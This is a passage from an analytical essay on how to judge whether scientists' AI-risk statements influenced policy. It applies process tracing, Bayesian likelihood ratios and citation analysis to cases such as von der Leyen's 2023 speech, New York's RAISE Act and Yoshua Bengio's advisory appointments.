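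Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing one barely weakens it. A suspect found holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but most murderers are not caught that way, so the lack of a gun doesn't clear a suspect. The equivalent here would be a dated drafting note in which an official proposes adding the duty because the scientists had asked for it.

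A doubly decisive test settles the question either way, as a bank's security film does when it shows the robbers' faces. For the bill, such a test would need something like a complete drafting history, with every version and the reason for each change. Van Evera thought these tests were rare. Most of the evidence political scientists work with, like the minister's speech, is what he called a straw in the wind, which is neither certain nor unique.

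The label a piece of evidence gets depends on what else one believes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a timid man is suspected of a savage killing. If timid men never commit such crimes, he has failed a hoop test and is innocent, but if they rarely do, his timidity is only a straw in the wind. The same is true of the drafting note. An official who already wanted the duty might cite the scientists to win an argument with a colleague, in which case the note would not be a smoking gun for their influence.

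### Likelihood ratios

The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman consider the four labels unnecessary, because evidence always supports a claim to some degree and never simply passes or fails it. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), they recommend asking directly how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if a rival were true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

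odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Start with odds of 1 to 3 that the statement mattered, which is a probability of 25%. Say that the minister would cite the statement in public with probability 0.8 if it mattered and 0.5 if it didn't. The ratio is 1.6, so finding the citation changes the odds to

1/3 × 1.6 = 0.53

or a probability of about 35%. Now the investigator finds the drafting note. Such notes are uncommon even when a statement matters, so give it a probability of 0.2 in that case, and 0.01 otherwise. The ratio is 20:

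0.53 × 20 = 10.7

The probability is now about 91%. The note alone would have raised it from 25% to 87%, so the citation adds only about four percentage points.

The same arithmetic works when an investigator looks for evidence and doesn't find it. Each row of the table starts again from 25%, and "absent" means that the investigator would have seen the evidence if it had existed.

| Evidence | Probability if the statement mattered | Probability if it didn't | Result if found | Result if absent |
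|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister cites the statement (straw in the wind) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 35% | 12% |
| A drafter knew of the proposal in time (hoop) | 0.98 | 0.6 | 35% | 2% |
| Dated drafting note (smoking gun) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 87% | 21% |
| Full drafting history traces the duty to the statement (doubly decisive) | 0.95 | 0.01 | 97% | 2% |

With these numbers, the minister's silence would be more informative than the citation. This is a reason to count the speeches in which a minister could easily have mentioned a statement but did not, as well as those that mention it.

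Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the logarithmic scale used for sound, on which a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest reserving the word "decisive" for about 30 decibels. The citation's ratio is 2 decibels and the note's is 13. They point out that an earlier textbook illustration of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, comes to only 6 decibels. Evidence of that strength would raise an investigator's probability from 25% to 57%.

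### Compared with what?

"The statement didn't matter" could mean several things, and the same evidence can favour one of them while counting against another. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist on comparing a claim with explicitly stated alternatives.

They demonstrate this on a real reform. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich, and the right-wing opposition, which had always resisted this, accepted it. Fairfield argues that the president shamed the opposition into it. Its candidate had been blaming the government for inequality, and the president publicly challenged the party to act on that concern. One piece of evidence is that the governing coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. If Chile's consensual institutions explained the reform, they should have worked on those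 earlier occasions too, so Fairfield and Charman put the ratio against that explanation at 1,000. Another rival explanation is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005. It fits the earlier failures almost as well as Fairfield's does, so the ratio against it is only about 2.

The same split can be applied to the minister's citation. Suppose there are two rival explanations, each with a probability of 37.5%. In the first, officials had already decided on the duty and wanted eminent support for it, so the probability that they would cite the statement is 0.9. In the second, they were reacting to an alarming new AI model and gave the scientists no thought, so the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the citation still raises the probability that the statement mattered from 25% to 35%. But it also raises the probability that officials used the statement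 as cover from 37.5% to 59%. Someone who tested the claim only against the second explanation would have called the citation good evidence, at a ratio of 8, and missed the explanation whose probability rose most.

These calculations require mutually exclusive explanations, but a new AI model and a statement may both have influenced the same official. Fairfield and Charman address this by defining each mixture as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly the model, partly the statement". This solves the logical problem, but it is hard to think of a document that would be likely under one mixture and unlikely under a slightly different one.

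### Ten citations from one briefing

One citation is weak evidence, but ten could be strong evidence if they were independent. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, their combined ratio would be about 110, enough to raise a probability from 25% to 97%.

But suppose a civil servant put one sentence about the statement into a briefing, and ten speechwriters copied it. Once the investigator knows about the briefing and has seen the first speech, each of the other nine has a ratio of about 1, because the speechwriters would have copied the sentence whether or not the statement had affected the bill. The combined ratio therefore stays at 1.6, and the probability stays at 35%.

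The general rule is to ask how probable each new item is given the hypothesis and everything already counted. Fairfield and Charman applied it in the Chilean case, where the former president and a finance ministry official both told Fairfield that the public challenge had worked. The two sources had presumably discussed the reform at length and shared an analysis of it, so the researchers counted their accounts as one piece of evidence.

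Shared mistakes can help reveal copying. If two speeches both gave the same inflated count of 50,000 signatures for the pause letter, they probably drew on the same source. An industry lobbyist's private complaint that "the scientists' letter got this clause in" would count for much more than another such speech, because the lobbyist has no reason to copy that source.

### Contribution analysis

Investigators can use contribution analysis, the evaluators' method introduced earlier, to decide which evidence to look for, which they can't do by weighing single items. The method requires them to write down the whole route from cause to result. Mayne described its six steps in a 2008 brief on agricultural aid programmes, and they can be adapted to assess a statement's effect on policy.

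1. State the causal question, the confidence needed and the other factors at work. Ask whether a contribution of the expected size is plausible at all.
2. Set out the theory of change, meaning the chain of results by which the cause should lead to the outcome, with the assumption behind each link and what could break it. The link from press coverage of a statement to a minister's briefing, for instance, assumes that the minister's staff respond to the press, and it could break if the coverage is all about a celebrity signatory.
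3. Gather the existing evidence on whether each result occurred, whether the assumptions hold and how strong the other influences were.
4. Assemble the "contribution story" and find its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on those links, for example through interviews, surveys or comparisons between places.
6. Revise the story, and return to the fourth step if it is still weak.

Mayne distinguishes results that a programme controls from those it influences directly and those it influences only indirectly. The organisers of a statement control its publication. They can directly influence the journalists and legislative staff they talk to, but a law is usually several steps further away. An evaluator can sometimes reasonably stop at an early result. For example, if nurses have given vaccinations, past research justifies assuming that the patients are immune. A count of signatures doesn't justify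 assuming that a statement led to a law, so an evaluation has to examine each step between the two.

In a passage quoted in TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, Mayne and the evaluator Barbara Befani argue that it is reasonable to call the programme a contributory cause if the steps and assumptions hold up and the analyst has accounted for other major influences. The second condition matters a great deal because every link from the statement to the clause might hold while a second chain, from a frightening new model to worried voters to the same minister, also holds.

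A story with many plausible links can still be unlikely as a whole. If it has five links, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has only a 33% chance. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) argues that methods of this kind give evaluators no guidance on how strongly their data support a claim, and proposes explicit criteria for judging this.

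### Three ways to measure influence

Researchers who study lobbying have faced the same problem for decades. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares the three approaches they have used most.

The most common method is process tracing. Its main weakness is that the evidence almost always has gaps. If the important conversation took place in private, a strict researcher will find a step missing and may conclude that there was no influence. Researchers also lack a standard for calling a group influential. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and wanted such decisions moved to the international level. The forum achieved both aims, yet the case study concluded that it was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. A few detailed cases, often chosen because they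 were controversial, are also a poor basis for general conclusions.

The second approach, attributed influence, is to survey the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts about how much influence the groups had. This is fairly easy, and the answers can cover every channel of influence at once, but they measure reputation. On European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. Experts may just repeat the accepted view. If AI policy specialists were asked which statement had mattered most, their answers would probably reflect, in part, which statement was most famous.

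The third approach, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. It can detect influence that nobody saw, and researchers can apply it to hundreds of decisions. Vannoni reports in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the field has recently converged on it. Its main weakness is that a group that wants what the public already wants will look powerful even if it had no influence. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall found in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* that the results also depend on how researchers measure success.

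This third approach works badly for scientists' statements. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* takes no position on any clause, so there is nothing to compare with the outcome. A demand as extreme as a moratorium can be compared, but the comparison can understate the scientists' influence. On a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a complete ban), suppose a government left to itself would choose 2, but scientists demand 10 and move it to 4. They have shifted the outcome by two points, yet they score poorly because it is still six points from their demand. A company that wanted 4 and never spoke to anyone gets a perfect score. Dür suspects that a similar problem explains why one study of the 1992 climate convention, which used a related method, attributed much less influence to the United States than to the European Union and Japan.

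He recommends combining approaches because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. That seems sensible, though he admits it is unclear what to do when the approaches give different results.

### Witnesses with something to gain

Interviews and surveys depend on people who have reasons to misreport influence. Organisers gain from claiming credit, because members and donors want to see results. Dür notes that they sometimes also gain from playing down their influence, since visible success can provoke opponents to organise. Politicians often deny outside influence to protect their reputation for independence, but one who wants to look well advised may advertise the scientists' support. Honest witnesses are also unreliable, because people remember the past in the light of what they learned later and turn unconnected events into a story.

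Fairfield and Charman deal with this by treating the evidence as the fact that a particular person made a particular claim. Suppose we start with a 25% probability that a statement worked, and its organiser would say "it worked" with probability 0.95 if it had and 0.8 if it hadn't. Hearing the organiser say so raises the probability to only 28%. If the organiser instead admits that the statement made no difference, the probability falls from 25% to 8%.

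The right ratio depends on the witness. The two Chilean informants had an obvious motive to tell their story, which made their government look clever and the opposition look selfish. Fairfield and Charman still judged the informants ten times more likely to tell it if it was true than if it was false, because they trusted the informants' knowledge and sincerity. A reader who has never met the informants might choose a lower number.

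Documents written at the time avoid some of these problems, but drafting files are usually not public. Van Evera describes a similar difficulty over the Spanish-American War of 1898, which some historians attribute to a conspiracy by American leaders to seize the Philippines. Critics object that no diary, letter or archive mentions a conspiracy, and the historians reply that good conspirators leave no records. How much the lack of records counts against the conspiracy depends on how likely it would have been to leave any.

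In the example of the bill, failing to find the drafting note in open files lowers the figure from 25% to 21%. If such a note had only a one in ten chance of becoming public, failing to find it would leave the figure almost exactly at 25%. Officials may also choose which notes to release. A government that used the scientists as cover would want to publish a note crediting them, so a note that officials volunteer deserves a lower ratio than one that a court forces them to hand over.

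### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured how often officials write such notes when a statement has had no effect, so the 0.01 is a guess. Critics can fairly ask whether multiplying guesses produces anything better than another guess that only looks precise.

Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. A physicist can usually derive the probability of a reading from theory and knowledge of the instrument, but there is no clear procedure for turning an interview into a number. Giving a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of range is also arbitrary. The method is also laborious. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform, with six pieces of evidence, was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well.

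Zaks (2022) goes further in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, arguing that a gap persists between this literature's principles and its practice. She asks whether the literature equips a reasonable scholar to analyse even the simplest case. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Fairfield and Charman had defended the method against her earlier criticisms, and the dispute is not settled.

The best reply is that the analysis makes visible the judgements people had to make anyway, a point that Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, credits to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys. Anyone who says "the minister cited the letter, so it clearly mattered" has assumed that ministers seldom cite letters that didn't matter. Stating that assumption as a number lets critics challenge it.

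Writing the numbers down also shows which of them matter. The citation and the note together have a ratio of 32. A sceptic who starts at 10% ends at 78%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 97%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 19. But if officials would write the note one time in ten without any real influence, rather than one time in a hundred, the original answer of 91% falls to 52%. Two people who disagree about the bill could therefore check how often that department credits outside experts with clauses it already wanted, instead of arguing about whether scientists are influential in general.

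## Citations and matching content in laws and official documents

People who believe that a scientists' statement changed policy usually point out that an official quoted it or that a law contains something its signatories asked for. Anyone can check both in public documents, which is probably why they come up far more often than drafting notes or private letters. How much they prove depends on where and when an official cited the statement, and on how many other people had proposed the same thing.

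### Where the citation appears

A citation in text that a legislature votes on is usually stronger evidence than one in a sponsor's press release. A sponsor can put almost anything in a press release, but the legislative text has to get past colleagues, lawyers and opponents. The table lists the places where a citation can appear, from strongest evidence to weakest.

| Place | What a citation there can show | What remains open |
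|---|---|---|
| Operative text (the clauses with legal force) | The cited document has a job in the law, such as setting a standard that companies must meet | Whether legislators wanted the duty before they chose the document |
| Legislative findings, or recitals in EU law (the reasons given before the clauses) | A majority accepted the document as a public reason for the law | Whether drafters added it after they had settled the clauses |
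| Committee analysis (a briefing that staff write before a vote) | Members had the argument in front of them when they voted | Whether it changed any votes |
| Sponsor's memo | The sponsor knew of the document by the filing date | Whether it shaped the bill or only helped to sell it |
| Press release | The sponsor expected the document to persuade the public | Whether the sponsor knew of it while drafting |
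| Speech | The speaker or a speechwriter knew of the document | Nearly everything else |

The operative text of a law seldom cites anything like an open letter, because courts and companies need something they can apply, and it is hard to see how a developer would comply with a sentence about extinction. It refers instead to things like standards, which developers can comply with. For example, the New York legislature's 2026 rewrite of the state's frontier AI law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to explain how their safety plans incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry consensus best practices".

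The date of a citation can reverse this ranking. If a minister quotes a statement in a speech and asks for a bill a month later, the speech is better evidence than a recital that negotiators added on the last night of talks.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The American scholar Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, distinguished three uses of evidence. In instrumental use, officials apply expert work directly to a decision. In conceptual use, the work changes how they understand a problem without settling any particular decision. In symbolic use, they cite it to justify a position they already hold. *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy* (Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann, 2025) attributes these distinctions to Weiss's 1980 work.

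Each use should leave different evidence. If the use was instrumental, the text should change between two drafts, after the drafter read the expert work and in the direction the experts recommended. If an official's understanding changed, that should be visible in private papers as well as public ones. For example, a department that had always treated AI as an issue of jobs and privacy might start asking its own analysts about loss of control. If the use was symbolic, the decision would predate the citation, and internal papers would show officials settling the matter without mentioning the experts.

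One official can use the same document in more than one way. Haunschild and colleagues describe a 2004 survey by Amara, Ouimet and Landry of how people in government used university research. About 40% said it was at least moderately important for instrumental purposes, 60% for conceptual ones and 52% for symbolic ones. These figures total far more than 100%, so many respondents must have reported more than one use. Evidence that a minister cited a statement for show therefore doesn't rule out that it also changed the minister's thinking.

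### Von der Leyen and the extinction statement

Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, quoted the full one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). The Commission proposes EU laws, and she uses this annual speech to announce its plans. She introduced the sentence as a recent warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated.

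She then called for a global framework for AI with three parts. The first was rules, and she cited the EU's AI Act as an example. She traced the Act to her 2019 political guidelines, which promised a legislative approach within 100 days. The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain why the EU proposed an AI law.

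For governance, she proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. It would bring together scientists, technology companies and independent experts, and cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. To encourage innovation, she announced that the EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its supercomputers.

The panel is the plan that the statement most plausibly caused. But the signatories had not asked for a panel, and von der Leyen used the same quotation to introduce the supercomputer plan, which would help more companies build AI. The quotation is therefore weak evidence that the statement led to either plan. She could also have got the idea for the panel elsewhere. The IPCC was an obvious model, and she said the new body would build on the Hiroshima Process, a set of talks on AI that the G7 countries had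 launched in May 2023, shortly before the statement came out.

Instrumental use seems unlikely because the sentence contains nothing a policymaker could apply. Symbolic use fits well, since a politician who wants Europe to lead on AI needs a reason for urgency, and the sentence, signed by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave her one. Conceptual use is also possible, because the Commission president was telling parliament that experts feared human extinction, and she would probably have found that harder to say if they had kept their fears private.

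Dated drafts of the speech could distinguish between these explanations. If a Commission paper from early 2023 already proposed an IPCC for AI, the statement did not supply the idea. If the proposal first appeared in June, in a note that discussed the statement, the case for influence would be much stronger. If a speechwriter added the quotation to a finished passage in September, that would suggest symbolic use.

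### The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, can be checked more closely because the dates of its drafts and of its sponsors' public statements are known. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the first version on 5 March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. Bores's bill, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), consists of definitions, duties and penalties. It has no legislative findings and cites no scientific report.

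The drafters could have read the *Science* paper, published in May 2024, and the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. But the sponsors are not known to have cited either until later.

On 12 May, Gounardes and Bores (2025) attacked a plan by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* said the plan disregarded "repeated warnings from scientists, engineers, and international bodies". The statement linked to Oxford University's announcement of the *Science* paper, without naming the paper, and to an Anthropic article arguing for targeted regulation. Gounardes and Bores were mainly defending states' right to legislate, and mentioned the RAISE Act as an example of sensible rules.

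*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), released when the Senate passed the bill on 12 June, quoted the Safety Report's warning about hacking, biological attacks and a loss of control over AI. It also mentioned scams, surveillance in China, and OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. So the Safety Report was one of several sources of alarm, and some of the others came from companies the bill would regulate.

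Both citations came after the March draft, but the May link came before two later versions of the bill, which Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, dates to 3 and 9 June. The *Science* paper could therefore have influenced the changes in those versions, and one would have to compare the texts to find out. New York bills also usually come with a sponsor's memo. If the March 2025 memo refers to either document, the first citation would date from the bill's introduction and would be stronger evidence than all the later press releases.

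The sponsors' later statements suggest a reason not to read much into their citations. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June. In July, while it awaited the governor's signature, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sam Altman is Right*, used a new warning by OpenAI's chief executive as an argument for it. That warning came too late to affect the text that legislators had passed. The sponsors also invoked "the literal godfathers of AI", a nickname for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and quoted a California expert report whose final version is dated 17 June, though a draft had circulated since March.

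These sponsors used whatever authoritative warning was available. That is normal advocacy, and nothing suggests that they were insincere, but it makes it more likely that they would have cited the scientists even if the scientists had no effect on the bill. The Safety Report quotation appeared again in July and in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the 19 December release announcing the governor's signature. Since the wording barely changed, the three appearances should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

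Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the condition that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced almost all of the act's text and brought it closer to California's new law. They also added ten paragraphs of findings, the act's first, in which the legislature could have credited the scientists. The New York State Senate text cites no scientific report or statement. It says that the major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and that the law was needed because not all developers were disclosing enough.

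The dates make it possible that the scientists influenced the RAISE Act, and the citations add little to that. The sponsors knew of the scientists' work by May 2025 and thought it would help their case. But press releases from after the bill's introduction can't show whether the work had helped persuade Bores to write a bill.

### What happens when researchers count citations

Public health researchers have tested much more systematically whether a citation in a policy document indicates influence. In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) collected 86 documents on childhood obesity that the government of New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015. They checked whether each document cited research and, if so, what purpose each citation served.

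Forty of the 86 documents (47%) cited research on obesity, and 27 (31%) cited peer-reviewed research on it. Of the 263 peer-reviewed publications that the documents cited, 80% appeared in only one document. More than a quarter of the documents were not public, so the researchers had to request them from the health ministry.

In a few cases the influence was clear. One plan stated that its programme for overweight children was adapted from an existing, tested one, and cited the research on it. More often a citation supported a sentence that officials could have written without the research. For example, the same plan cited a 1988 study for the claim that parents matter when children change their habits. A government submission elsewhere cited a paper for the definition of an overweight child, which had little to do with the policy the submission supported.

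Newson and colleagues could not tell why officials repeatedly cited some papers on the dangers of obesity rather than similar ones. One possibility they raise is that officials copied the references from earlier policy documents. They also usually could not find out how officials had come across the research. The main exceptions were parliamentary inquiries, where the record sometimes showed a researcher presenting a report that the committee then cited.

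They concluded that a citation shows the research was accessible and relevant, but not necessarily that it had an effect. They found it very hard to separate instrumental from symbolic use, and impossible to detect conceptual use by this method. The study covers one subject in one Australian state, and a single researcher did the coding, so the percentages may not apply to AI, but the difficulty of inferring motives from a reference list probably does.

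Larger databases have since made citations easier to count. The best known is Overton, which collects policy documents from around the world and links them to the research they cite. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined about 17.5 million of its documents and found scholarly references in only 7.7%, though the share varied widely by country, language and subject. Overton describes policy citations as "one narrow measure of evidence use". It also counts think tank papers as policy documents, and Haunschild and colleagues found that think tanks cite research on public policy more often than governments do. A high count for the *Science* paper might therefore come mainly from think tanks.

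Automated searches also produce false matches. In *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use* (2025), a research unit at Oxford looked for official uses of its own 110 articles on maternal and newborn health. The researchers read every document the search returned and found 14 that mentioned an article only in a list of excluded evidence. After they discarded these and other errors, 134 citations remained, covering 43 of the articles.

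The median delay between an article and a citation was 183 weeks, or about three and a half years. At that pace, a typical citation of the *Science* paper would appear in late 2027. AI policy may well move faster than maternity care, but a low citation count in 2026 is poor evidence that officials ignored the paper.

A high citation count may mostly measure publicity. In *Societal and scientific impact of policy research*, Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2024) studied nearly 125,000 articles from policy journals and found that news coverage predicted citation in policy documents better than academic citation did. Officials may learn about research from the news, or journalists and officials may be drawn to the same subjects. Either way, we would expect officials to cite a statement by Turing Award winners that led the news, even if it did not affect their decisions.

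The most useful recent work examines the text around the references. Distel, Grimpe and Poetz (*From Evidence to Impact*, 2026) studied guidelines that tell doctors how to diagnose and treat diabetes. They looked for "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference, and "token citations", where the research has a formal reference but the text doesn't credit it. Both were widespread. Hidden citations were more common for research that experts judged to have a greater effect on patients and their carers, while token citations were more common for research that other scientists cited a lot.

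By these definitions, von der Leyen's quotation resembles a hidden citation, because she credited the experts in words but gave no reference. The link to Oxford's announcement in the RAISE sponsors' statement is closer to a token citation. This comparison is not enough to conclude that the extinction statement mattered more, since a political speech differs greatly from a diabetes guideline. But a count of formal references would have included the link and missed the quotation, which is the stronger of the two.

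### Matching content

If citations are unreliable, one can instead compare what scientists requested with what governments enacted. A match is good evidence of influence only if officials would have been unlikely to think of the same policy without the scientists.

The *Science* paper is the best of the four consensus statements for this test because its demands are specific. The table compares some of them with the RAISE bill of March 2025 and the amended text of January 2026.

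| Demand in the *Science* paper | March 2025 bill | January 2026 text | How distinctive is the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | No | No | Very |
| Incident reports | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Hardly, since aviation and medicine have them |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No section on employees | Hardly, since many American laws include it |
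| Deep access for outside auditors from the start of development | Partly, through a yearly outside audit | Partly, since developers must describe how they use outside assessors | The audit is common, the early access is not |
| Safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers | No, but a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No, but published safety plans and risk summaries | Fairly, though nuclear regulators already used safety cases |
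| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | No | No | Hardly, since Sam Altman proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023 |
| Requirements that take effect automatically at set levels of capability | No | Partly, since developers set thresholds of their own | Fairly, though some companies had similar policies |

Almost all the matches are in rows where the demand was ordinary. A law that set the same one-third share for research budgets would be the best evidence of influence, because a legislator working alone would be unlikely to choose that fraction. But neither version of the RAISE Act deals with research budgets, and no major AI law of these years sets such a quota.

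Some invented probabilities show how little this absence proves. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a law's drafter relied on the paper. A drafter who did might have only a 5% chance of including the one-third rule, because it is expensive and hard to enforce, while a drafter who had never seen the paper might have a 0.05% chance. Finding the rule in the law would then raise the probability that the drafter relied on the paper from 25% to 97%, but not finding it would lower the probability only to 24%. If the corresponding chances for an incident-reporting clause were 90% and 70%, finding that clause would raise the probability from 25% to only 30%.

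This is a general weakness of the test, because officials are most likely to adopt demands that are familiar and easy to carry out and defend, and many other people have made those demands too. Unusual demands would identify their source, but they tend not to pass. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn a street that doesn't exist so that they can recognise copies of their map. People drafting a statement could similarly include a harmless detail, such as an odd deadline, if they wanted to trace its influence later.

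How New York's bill changed is more informative than the number of matches. The bill was closest to the *Science* paper in March 2025, before the sponsors are known to have cited the paper. By January 2026 the bill had lost its whistleblower section, its mandatory yearly audit and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, although the sponsors had spent much of that time quoting scientists. This counts against the idea that the paper shaped the later versions. But the paper could still have affected the March draft, and the bill might have become even weaker if no scientist had spoken.

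When the wording can be traced to a source, that source tends to be other legislation. The March bill requires developers to write a "safety and security protocol" against "critical harm" and covers models that cost more than $100 million to train. All of these had appeared in a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The January 2026 text has a revenue threshold of $500 million, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as identical to the one in California's later law. The text's findings also list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers, which looks very much like a phrase that drafters copied from California.

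The RAISE Act's central duty, to publish a safety plan and follow it, may have come from AI companies' own promises rather than from the *Science* paper. According to Gounardes's June release, many large AI companies had already promised to write such plans, and the bill would make them compulsory. The 2026 findings contain a similar statement. Scientists may have helped to persuade the companies, or the California legislators, whose bills several scientists supported. If so, they influenced the New York law indirectly, and comparing the *Science* paper with the RAISE Act would not reveal that influence.

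The extinction statement proposes no specific policy, so it can't be tested this way. The RAISE Act deals with the same general worry, but its threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction. The amended act covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The statement's wording might still show up in what officials said or wrote. Its signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so researchers could count how often officials made the same comparison before and after 30 May 2023. A sharp rise, especially in papers officials did not expect to publish, would be some evidence of conceptual use. But journalists often repeated the comparison too, so researchers would have to work out which officials took it from the statement and which took it from the news. In many cases the officials themselves may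 not have known.

### Influence without a citation

Scientists can strongly influence a law that never mentions them. The original RAISE bill had no findings section, so it had no place for a citation. It was almost as likely to omit the *Science* paper if Bores had consulted it as if he hadn't, so the omission should barely change an investigator's opinion. The paper's absence from the 2026 findings is slightly stronger evidence against its influence, because the legislature was listing its reasons. But legislators had just reached a compromise with the governor, and they might have preferred to avoid a source that some of the affected companies disliked.

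Newson and colleagues found many uses of research that a reference list would not show. Some documents gave research findings with no source. Others cited a review that officials had commissioned, but not the individual studies behind it. One government submission included an acknowledgement that it had taken material word for word from reports by a university centre that the health department funded. Without that acknowledgement, a reader would have had to compare the texts to find the copied material.

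Investigators can make the same comparison for AI laws, using software that finds shared passages to check a bill against the *Science* paper, scientists' submissions to legislators, earlier bills and companies' safety policies. The dates of the documents that share a phrase would then show which of them could have been its source. This method relies on shared wording, so it would miss an argument that someone made only in conversation.

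Scientists may influence policymakers more through conversation than through writing. Surveys reviewed by Haunschild and colleagues found that academic literature was among the sources policymakers used least, and that they preferred to ask colleagues or talk to experts directly. An official who can talk directly to a Turing Award winner has little need to cite that scientist's open letter.

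## Signatories in advisory and official posts

Some signatories have had that kind of access. Yoshua Bengio signed all four statements. Since 2023 he has chaired an international scientific report for the British government, helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI companies and become co-chair of a United Nations panel. A government might appoint a signatory for reasons unrelated to the statements, so these appointments don't prove that governments took the statements seriously.

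### Four explanations of an appointment

| Explanation | Causal chain | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement earned the post | Statement → officials notice the signatory → appointment | Officials first approach the scientist after the statement and mention it in their private reasons. Little-known signatories get posts too. |
| Prior eminence | Eminence → signature, and separately eminence → appointment | The scientist held similar posts before signing. Equally eminent scientists who didn't sign also get posts. |
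| Selection of advisers | Officials' existing views → appointment of a scientist who shares them | The policy is older than the appointment. Officials passed over equally eminent scientists who disagreed with them. |
| The post carried the influence | Appointment → access, staff and official authority → policy | Officials act on advice the scientist gave in the post. Someone who never signed has as much effect in a similar post. |

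The last row covers what happens after an appointment, while the others cover why the appointment was made, so more than one can be true. If Bengio got a post because of the pause letter and then used that post to change a policy, the letter contributed to the policy indirectly. If he would have got the post anyway, his advice may have mattered a great deal even though the letter had no effect.

Bengio is so famous that his appointment alone is weak evidence that signing a statement helped him get the post. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government looking for a chair would pick him with probability 0.3 if signatures influenced the choice and 0.25 if they didn't. His appointment would raise the probability that signatures mattered from 25% to only 29%. If a little-known lecturer had signed and then got the job, the two probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.002, and the appointment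 would raise the probability that signatures mattered from 25% to 77%.

### How Bengio became a chair

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the attending countries agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said on 2 November that he had proposed an expert panel a week earlier, inspired by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. He introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and a "godfather of AI". He didn't mention any of the statements Bengio had signed, but he wanted the support of both the United States and China, so he had good reason to avoid a controversial letter.

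The UK government (2023) justified choosing Bengio by saying that he was the world's most-cited computer scientist, had founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, and already advised both Britain and the United Nations. He had founded Mila and won the Turing Award years before the pause letter, but his British advisory role was more recent. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places him on the expert advisory board of the government's AI taskforce by September 2023, a few months after the first two statements. The statements could therefore have brought him to British officials' attention. But Canada had sought his advice well before that, putting him on its AI advisory council in 2019.

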